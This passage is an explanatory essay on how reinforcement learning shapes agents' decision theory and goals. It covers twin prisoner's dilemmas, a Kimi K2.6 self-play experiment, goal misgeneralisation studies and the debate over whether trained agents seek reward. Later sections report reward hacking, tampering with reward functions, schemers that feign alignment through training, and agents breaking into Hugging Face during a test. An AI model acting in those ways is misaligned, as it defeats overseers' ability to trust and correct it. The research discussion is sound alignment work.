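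At first sight, reinforcement learning should produce evidential choices. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers a simple learning rule, often called the law of effect, of doing whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. If an agent and its copy have always acted alike, the agent has received a reward of 3 after every cooperation and 1 after every defection, so under this rule it cooperates. The average reward that has followed an action is an estimate of E[R | a], and the rule uses it regardless of whether the action caused the reward.

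### Environments that respond to the policy

Work on Q-learning seems to suggest the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments where the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their example, other drivers can't tell whether a self-driving car will drive carefully or aggressively on a particular day, but they learn how cars of this type usually behave. Once they know that the car is timid, they cut in front of it.

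In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the closed box, and fills that box with that probability. The closed box contains 10 or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. The average rewards are:

- taking only the closed box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- following the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. Yet for any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

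Bell and colleagues prove that a large class of learners cannot settle on the best policy in this Newcomb's problem. If a Q-learner settles on a policy, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, then the policy must be ratifiable. This means that every action the policy takes is among the best available to an agent following it. Otherwise the estimates would eventually show a better action and the learner would change its policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, so a learner that settles gets 5 instead of 10.

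When an agent plays against a copy of itself, its policy is ratifiable exactly when the two copies' policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets this condition. In a game where two copies each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if their choices differ, three policies are ratifiable. One of them is to always choose B, so a learner can settle on the worse option there too.

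Against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who knows its policy, a learner does best by choosing each move a third of the time, and some value-based learners find this policy. Other problems can prevent a learner from converging. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one where it predicts the traveller will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a Q-learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't converge to that policy.

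The theorem also requires the agent to explore enough that its estimates are accurate for actions it rarely takes. An agent that explores too little could keep taking one box because it never learned the reward for taking both, like the pricing agents that never tested a lower price.

Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners are consistent with the theorem. As long as an agent's policy changes slowly, its previous and present actions come from almost the same policy, so the game against its own past is an environment of this type. Defecting gives ½ more reward under every policy and is the only ratifiable choice. The Q-learners that mostly cooperated had not settled on a policy. They kept switching between the two actions, and their estimates mixed rewards from periods when they were behaving differently. They were still switching after 50,000 rounds, although there is no proof that they would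 continue forever.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

Language models usually learn by policy gradients rather than from a table of estimates, but training against copies can push them in the same direction. An August 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reports an experiment on whether such training would change a model's views on decision theory as well as its play. The model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

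Each of the 32 prompts described a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each choose whether to hold or slash their price. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 2, or 10 in some prompts, and a lone cooperator got −1. The prompts avoided terms such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but the model reliably recognised the game.

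At each training step the model produced 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters graded each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade fell above or below the group's average. This is a variant of GRPO, the method Piche and colleagues used in their social dilemmas.

Suppose that a share c of a large group cooperates and that a lone defector gets 2. The grades are then:

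- cooperators: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1
- defectors: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c
- group average: c(2c − 1) + (1 − c)2c = c

When a share c of the group cooperates, the average payoff is also c. Relative to that average, cooperators score c − 1, which is negative whenever anyone defects, and defectors score c, which is positive whenever anyone cooperates. If 90% cooperate, for example, the average is 0.9, cooperators get 0.8 and defectors get 1.8. Training on any mixed group therefore makes defection more likely in the next step, which drives both the share of cooperators and the average payoff towards zero.

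In a group of 16, where no response meets itself, defectors lead by 17/15 instead of 1, so the conclusion is the same. If all 16 responses make the same choice, there is nothing to reinforce, but unanimous cooperation lasts only until some response defects. Where a lone defector gets 10, the average payoff is 9c − 8c², where c is the fraction of the group that cooperates. As cooperation declines, this average rises to a peak of about 2.5 at c = 9/16, then also falls to zero.

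Training converged after 70 steps. At the start, the model wrote in its reasoning about the market stalls that an identical copy would make the same choice, and it held its price. At step 70 it still mentioned that the other vendor was the same model, but wrote that slashing its price would earn more whatever the other vendor did, and it slashed.

A reader commented under the post that it is a catastrophic failure of the algorithm if training lowers its own average reward. Someone replied that the trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent. The reward falls because the opponent is a copy and changes too, as with the independent learners discussed earlier.

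### From playing to endorsing

Training also changed the model's answers to abstract questions. The experimenters asked it 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. On DTBench, a benchmark with 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. This was a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with the evidential theory. Only three of the 24 were on questions about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors, several parties or purely abstract points, so the model had not just memorised an answer to the game it trained on.

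It is less clear that the model acquired a stable view. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes 0 out of 20 times before training and 18 out of 20 times afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no all 20 times both before and after training.

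A model may also act on a decision theory without endorsing it. On the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Mallen explains why this kind of training reinforces defection, but adds that a reward-seeking model need not endorse causal decision theory in a philosophy discussion, because it might expect a reward for endorsing evidential decision theory. The Kimi result shows that behaviour in games can carry over into stated opinions, at least in this model.

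Evidential decision theory doesn't always recommend cooperating in this game. Two copies of a language model share a probability of cooperating, but each draws its own answer at random. If the model knows that probability exactly, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the copy, and it should defect even under evidential decision theory. If it thinks every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate that the copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. With a lone defector getting 2, cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Only a model that believes it leans strongly one way, without knowing which, should cooperate on evidential grounds. A model could therefore have learned to defect without changing its decision theory, although the benchmark answers suggest that this model's decision theory did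 change.

The experimenters stress that they have shown only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment, designed to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror it so directly. In ordinary multi-agent training, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker and noisier, and later training might easily override it. But companies may do far more than 70 steps of multi-agent training, and the experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be.

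### What each procedure holds fixed

Some of these procedures teach cooperation and others teach defection because they assign credit using different comparisons. In each game, one can change a single action while keeping the policy fixed, or change the policy and let the rest of the situation respond. In the game against one's own past, cooperating once lowers the present reward by ½, while switching from always defecting to always cooperating raises the average reward by ½. The corresponding changes are −1 and +1 in Kimi's game with a temptation of 2, and −5 and +5 for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

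| Procedure | What it compares | What it holds fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy gradient at γ = 0, against own past** | Actions drawn from one policy | The previous action | Defection |
| **Group-relative training of Kimi** | Responses from one model | The other responses in the group | Defection |
| **Q-learning that settles** | Actions under the final policy | The policy to which the environment responds | A ratifiable policy |
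| **Q-learning that keeps switching** | Average rewards from different periods | Neither the previous action nor the policy | Occasionally cooperation |
| **Population-based training** | Whole learners, each with its own past | Neither the previous action nor the policy | Often cooperation |
| **Population-based training with swapping** | Whole learners, each with another's past | The learner's inherited situation | Mostly defection |

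Oesterheld's argument about the law of effect likewise yields cooperation if the agent's action itself is correlated with the copy's action. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, so once the policy has settled, the action drawn on any one occasion is not correlated with what is in the box. They note that if the predictor instead foresaw the actual action with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary learning environment, and a Q-learner could learn to take one box because doing so would be followed by more money. Similarly, if two copies of Kimi used the same random numbers and always gave the same answer, every cooperator would earn 1 and every defector 0, and training on those payoffs would reinforce cooperation.

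Whether training selects for reward in the current round or for something wider can also depend on how the designer computes the reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees how much money the agent received, but the overseer's decision theory determines this if the overseer sees only the agent's choice and has to estimate the payoff.

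Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, the closed box holds $1 million or nothing, and the open box holds $1,000. An overseer who reasons evidentially will score taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory will then take one box, because its choice causes the score. In the Kimi experiment, the grade came from the other responses in the group, which the response being graded could not affect.

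An agent could also learn by predicting instead of by repeating what earned reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyses idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. What such an agent learns about itself can change what it expects of similar agents, so it can cooperate with them for evidential reasons. The most general version of the analysis relies on the reflective oracles described earlier, which no computer can fully implement.

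Comparing whole policies, as population-based training does, is more practical. A reader commenting on the Kimi experiment proposes evolution strategies, which makes small random changes to a model's weights and keeps those that raise the score. If both copies received the same changes, a version more inclined to cooperate would meet an opponent that was also more cooperative, and would score higher. Nobody has yet reported this test on Kimi.

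*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives reasons why a designer might or might not want that outcome. Copies that reason causally might find it harder to cooperate on a harmful plan, but they may also be more likely to fight each other over resources inside the company that runs them. A payoff table for two copies leaves out both effects, so the designer has to weigh them before deciding which of the two behaviours training should produce.

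## Does a trained agent pursue its reward, or something that went along with it?

Training changes an agent until its choices earn high reward in the situations it trains on, but different goals can lead to the same choices. The paint shop's agent, for example, might have learned either to make a profit or to undercut its rival. Such goals lead to different behaviour only when the situation changes.

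### Three kinds of objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of an agent's weights. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimiser and its selection criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return.

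A trained agent may itself be an optimiser. For instance, a neural network might predict the results of several plans and pick the one with the best prediction. Such an agent is called a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to compare plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but training produces the mesa-objective, which can be any criterion that led to good performance during training.

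The behavioural objective is what a system appears to optimise, judging from its behaviour. Formally, it is the reward function that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Unlike a mesa-objective, it does not require the system to contain a search process. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, but we can still assign it the trivial behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

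Many of the agents that play repeated games do little or no planning. A tit-for-tat player that stores four probabilities looks up its next move, so it has no mesa-objective, although an observer could describe its play as an attempt to secure cooperation. A Q-learner is a borderline case because it compares its estimates before acting, but its programmer built in that comparison.

Suppose an agent trains in mazes where it earns 1 for reaching a door, and every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go for either. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. They call the problem of closing this gap inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what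 the designer intended.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents pursuing something that went along with their reward instead of the reward itself. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

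This is the goal misgeneralisation described earlier, since the agent kept its skill but did not pursue the intended goal. Getting stuck or falling into a pit would have been a failure of capability instead. The reward function was correct, because the agent received a reward of 10 if and only if it got the coin.

An agent's success rate can hide the fact that it is pursuing something other than its reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small lead may only be due to its having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

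In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward gave no reason to prefer shape to colour, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In one maze game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though this gained nothing and delayed its reward.

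We may not be able to assign a single goal to the whole agent. Each agent had an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to assign high value to a particular location.

### Following a partner into negative reward

In a game, other players' behaviour can also coincide with reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that earlier researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The correct order changed from game to game, and the agent did not know it at the start. It earned a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

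Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, and its reward became increasingly negative. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

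The experiment is good evidence that an agent can train on reward, and even observe it, without acting to get more of it. But the expert was always right in training, so the agent presumably had little chance to learn what to do when following the expert brought a negative reward. An agent trained with partners of mixed quality might have learned to check whether following them was rewarded.

The experiment shows a behavioural objective but doesn't establish whether the agent has a mesa-objective. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal but that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent any goal internally.

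Sometimes an agent's own success creates the new situation. In another of their games, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made further shields useless, but this agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had seen stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

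A third game resembles Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game described earlier, but has only one agent. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Overuse of a common resource can therefore come from a habit that was rewarded earlier in training, even without competition.

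Agents that learn together routinely face new situations. The pricing agents faced one when researchers paired them with agents they had not trained with, and they lost most of their profit. That loss alone does not show whether they had lost their skill at coordinating or were skilfully pursuing something that no longer earned much profit.

### Training where the goals differ

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. A designer who knows which goals her agent might confuse can add such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a training method that could find them automatically.

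They first prove that standard training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Standard training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops slightly short of the best possible average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can lower the agent's return, and let ε be the shortfall at which training stops. Pursuing the wrong goal in every level lowers the average return by at most α, so training may stop at an agent that does this if α is no larger than ε, for example when α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02.

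Levels of this kind may be much more common after training. If they make up a share β of the levels the agent meets, and it can lose more than C in each by pursuing the wrong goal, the theorem allows a shortfall of more than βC. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall can exceed 0.45.

The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. Regret here means how much less reward the agent gets on a level than the best policy for that level would. The regret used earlier for repeated games compared players with the best fixed action instead. An adversary, another part of the training program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. If an agent in a maze heads for the corner and ignores the cheese it is supposed to find, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

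Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is best in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls short of the best return by at most ε in each level, and therefore by at most ε on average over any mix.

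The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied α, the share of training levels that distinguished the goals, from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given standard training misgeneralised in two of the mazes until α reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, one of the two that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% and some succeeded at lower values.

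The most advanced method, which also edits existing levels and calculates the best possible return exactly, worked in all three mazes at every share of goal-distinguishing levels above zero. Real tasks rarely allow that calculation, and when the method had to estimate the best return from past play, it did worse than standard training on a maze with keys and chests. If no training level distinguished the goals, the methods failed unless the adversary's edits could create one that did. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

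In a game, the adversary could choose opponents instead of mazes, but the agent wouldn't know at the start which opponent it was facing. Suppose that, at γ = 0.9, the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player. The agent can't tell them apart until it defects. If it never defects, it gets 30 from the cooperator when 40 was possible, a regret of 10. If it defects at once, it gets 13 from the grim-trigger player when 30 was possible, a regret of 17. The agent minimises its worst-case expected regret by defecting at once with a probability of about 37% and otherwise never defecting, which gives an expected regret of about 6.3 against either opponent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem for agents that can't see which level they are in, but its guarantee is weaker because it must allow for this unavoidable regret.

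### Turner's argument about reward

In these experiments, the agents pursued something other than reward. Many researchers have still expected very capable agents to pursue reward itself, and so to try to seize control of whatever produces it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this expectation does not follow from how training works.

He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating a pizza over the pizza itself. The definition concerns only choices, so a reward optimiser does not need to represent reward internally or search for ways to get it.

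Policy-gradient training uses reward only to update the agent's parameters. The agent doesn't have to observe the reward, and no step in the update makes the agent seek it.

Turner gives the example of a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While it tidies, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens tendencies related to them. If the robot later works out that the button causes its updates, it could press the button itself, but that would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it therefore has a reason not to press it.

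Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only at a goal and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward. He adds that evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

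Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the highest-reward policy, but they assume that it explores enough to discover every large reward. Turner compares a learner that misses a large reward to a person who never tries a drug they would find extremely rewarding. The pricing agents that never tested a lower price were in a similar position.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. The argument fits Q-learning less well because a Q-learner chooses actions by comparing estimates of return. Even so, tampering with the reward would have the highest estimate in a Q-learner's table only if the agent had already tried it or the programmer had set a high starting estimate for it.

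### Where reward and task differ slightly

In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should therefore select for reward-seeking over time. If a human rater wrongly rejects one good answer in twenty, an agent that always gives good answers will be approved 95% of the time, while an agent that predicts the rater's errors can be approved every time. Christiano argued that an agent would learn to aim at the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

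Steve Byrnes pointed out that the order of events matters. In an agent's first few examples, reward and task completion may coincide, and the agent may come to value either or both. If it comes to value the task and then becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values. Byrnes would still soften Turner's claim that an agent won't try to maximise reward, saying only that it won't necessarily do so.

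According to Lukas Finnveden, a trained agent could end up pursuing the task rather than the reward if the two differed only when the agent seized control of the reward. He finds this less plausible if the two always differ slightly, as when human ratings serve as the reward and an agent can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like.

In most of the games in the earlier sections, a program computes the reward exactly from the payoffs, so maximising reward is the same as maximising payoffs unless the agent tampers with the program. Christiano's argument is therefore weak for these games, and a learned goal is more likely to differ from the reward in the way the CoinRun agent's did. The argument is stronger for language models, whose reward often comes from a human or another model that can misjudge an answer.

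Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, objected that it already made Turner's basic point. Turner replied that the paper still calls the reward an objective, whereas he regards it as a schedule for strengthening behaviour. They disagree largely about wording, since both accept that reward affects an agent by reinforcing what it already does.

### Specification gaming and reward optimisation

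Since 2022, language models have often cheated on their tasks, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Some people took this as evidence against Turner. He replies that "reward hacking", the usual term for such cheating, covers two different behaviours. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it.

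The paint shop's agent games its specification if it sells at cost to collect the bonus for each customer. It optimises reward if it edits the profit figure in the file that the training program reads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classifies this tampering as a form of goal misgeneralisation.

According to Turner, developers have so far seen almost nothing but specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead its model Claude in stages towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper. But a model could still choose its ordinary answers because they score well, and Turner accepts that nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

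Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it started early in training, when the agent would not yet have a concept of reward. But a language model has already learned about reward from text when its reinforcement learning begins, so this training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner also suspects that models learn from the same text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and then pursue it themselves.

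Turner therefore thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he used to, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He would concede he was wrong if published work showed an ordinarily trained system that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

### Different motives that all earn full reward

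In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour. They ask which patterns of thinking lead an agent to act in ways that make those same patterns more likely to survive training and guide its later behaviour. Three kinds of motive can do equally well:

| | Why it earns full reward in training | What it may do elsewhere |
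|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeker** | It aims at the reward, or at something close to it | Take control of the reward if it can |
| **Schemer** | It has another long-term goal and needs to survive training to pursue it | Pursue that goal when doing so is safe |
| **Bundle of proxies** | It follows many rules that each worked in training | Follow the rules where they no longer work |

Reward alone can't determine which of these motives an agent learns, because they lead to the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 sequel, considers other factors that might. A reward-seeker and a schemer each apply a single goal to every task, so every task can reinforce that goal. This may favour them over an agent that follows many separate rules. But a schemer must also reason that reward serves its long-term goal, and be ready to stop seeking reward when it no longer does.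 Training never uses that readiness, so it might fade, leaving a reward-seeker. These are plausibility arguments that the sequel does not test in experiments.

An agent that seeks reward may care about the total reward in an episode (the set of actions that share a reward) or only about the return credited to its current action. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, so the two motives lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour in the game against one's own past, where cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that cares about its total reward cooperates in every round but the last. At γ = 0, an agent that cares about the return on its current action always defects, and policy-gradient training without an outer loop favours this agent.

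Other agents may aim to be kept and used, even if that means earning less reward. If the paint shops' supplier keeps the version with the highest average profit across all its clients, a version that aims to be kept would avoid undercutting another client's shop, even on days when doing so would earn its own shop more.

Redwood Research suggests that developers could detect many reward-seeking models by truthfully offering a model control of its own training inside an isolated system. A model that pursues only its current reward should set that reward to its maximum, if it believes the offer. A model that aims to be deployed has a reason to decline. If developers then train against the behaviour they detect, they may select for models whose motives are harder to notice.

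The behavioural selection model leaves out some influences on motives. An agent's own reflection could change what it aims at, and so could ideas it picks up from other agents after training.

### When the starting point decides

If two motives earn the same reward, training favours the one that was more common beforehand. A 2026 post by the alignment research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, shows this with an agent that has a numerical preference for each motive, like the preferences for actions described earlier. Each update changes a preference in proportion to the motive's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

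Suppose the pricing agent initially aims at profit 20% of the time, at undercutting 10% of the time and at nothing useful otherwise. Profit and undercutting both earn 1, and the rest earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so both useful motives have an advantage of 0.7. With a step size of 1, the preference for profit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while the preference for undercutting rises by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

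If training takes small steps, by the time the agent succeeds 98% of the time, it aims at profit in about 90% of cases and at undercutting in about 8%. If the starting shares were reversed, it would end up aiming mostly at undercutting, with exactly the same reward curve. When each update uses only a few samples, chance can decide which aim becomes dominant, even if both start out equally common.

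Training may also change traits that the reward never scored, as the shift in Kimi K2.6's stated views on decision theory suggests. Geodesic stresses that the toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

The group also models tasks that an agent can solve honestly 80% of the time, while cheating always earns the reward. An agent that rarely cheats at first learns to solve the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. In this model, small differences between the reward and the task eventually matter, as Christiano argued, although starting with an agent that rarely cheats can delay the effect.

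### When reasoning about reward spreads

Another 2026 toy model, *Physics of RL*, explores when a language model should begin to think explicitly about reward. It defines a reward-seeker loosely, as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. The expected reward on each task is

ps + (1 − p)h

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and h is its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. Training can raise all three.

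Suppose an agent reasons about reward with probability p = 0.01, earning an average reward of s = 0.5 when it does and h = 0.3 when it relies on habit. The model treats p, s and h as S-shaped functions of underlying numbers that training adjusts. The gradient for the number behind p is p(1 − p)(s − h), about 0.002, while the gradient for the number behind h is (1 − p)h(1 − h), about 0.21. The habits improve roughly 100 times as fast, so they catch up before reasoning about reward spreads.

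Training on many tasks can reverse this. Reasoning about reward may carry over from one task to another, while habits specific to one task may not help in the next. If the reasoning carries over fully, training on 100 tasks reinforces it about 100 times as strongly as training on one, so it can grow before the habits catch up. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more tasks it needs to outweigh the habits, and the relationship between its initial frequency and the number of tasks needed is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

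These results assume that reasoning about reward helps to begin with and carries over at least as well as the habits do. The model also assumes that better habits don't make a reward-seeker more skilled, which its author considers unrealistic. If the model is roughly right, a pricing agent trained on a single market has little need to represent reward, and reward-seeking is more likely in a language model trained on thousands of different tasks.

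There is little direct evidence about current language models. *Physics of RL* mentions that its author and colleagues have seen reasoning about reward emerge naturally. Redwood Research sees signs of similar motives in some current models but gives no measurements. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

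None of these observations meets Turner's standard, because none shows a model reliably giving up the task for the reward. A model that writes about getting a high reward may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating training text about AI systems. It may also be pursuing the reward as a means to something else. An agent that investigates a scorer may be pursuing a high score, or it may have learned from many earlier tasks that knowing the scoring rules helps it complete the task.

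## Can an agent's goal be inferred from how it plays?

If several motives can earn full reward in training, an observer must infer an agent's motive from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the formal version of this task, starts from a policy or a record of play and looks for a reward that the policy would maximise. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and began by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal, a very large set.

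### Why many rewards fit the same play

A reward that never varies makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves the best policy unchanged. Not all cases are as easy to recognise as these.

Suppose a player cooperates with a grim-trigger partner at γ = 0.9, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. We then charge the player 10 at the start of every round that follows mutual cooperation, and pay it 9 at the end of every round in which both cooperate. If both have just cooperated, another such round now earns 3 − 10 + 9 = 2, so steady cooperation returns 20 instead of 30. Defecting earns 4 − 10 = −6 at once and 1 in each later round, so it returns 3 instead of 13. The return of every other policy also falls by exactly 10, because each payment of 9 cancels the next round's charge of 10, which is discounted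 to 9, and only the first charge remains.

The same play is therefore optimal under both rewards, but for different reasons. Under the original reward, the player cooperates because it would lose more from later retaliation than it would gain by defecting now. Under the altered reward, defecting makes the player worse off immediately, so even a player that ignored future rewards would cooperate. This kind of change, called potential shaping, always preserves the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses it and describes the other changes that preserve them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for agents that randomise in a particular way in a single environment, the only sources of ambiguity about the reward are potential shaping and changes in cases that never come up.

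*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much about an agent's rewards remains unknown after observing its behaviour. The agents it considers take better actions more often but take every action sometimes, so the exact probabilities contain information about how much better one action is than another. A player who remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma faces four situations with two actions in each, which makes eight unknown rewards against a fixed partner. The observer learns only four independent probabilities, so four numbers remain undetermined.

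Cao and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant after seeing the agent pursue it with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. A new partner can create a different environment, because the same actions then lead to different situations. However, the proof relies on the agent acting optimally in both environments, and an agent whose training has stopped may keep using its old policy with the new partner.

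The ambiguity doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants a good policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is harder, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the old situation may lead to different behaviour there.

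### Separating goals from mistakes

All these results assume that the agent is good at pursuing its goal, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Given a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any policy.

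An agent that always defects may be competently pursuing its own payoff. It may instead be competently trying to harm its partner, who loses 3 with each defection, or it may want mutual cooperation and reliably choose the wrong action. More observations will not show which explanation is right, because each goal can be paired with a planner, a model of how the agent turns goals into actions, so that all three explanations predict the same action in every situation.

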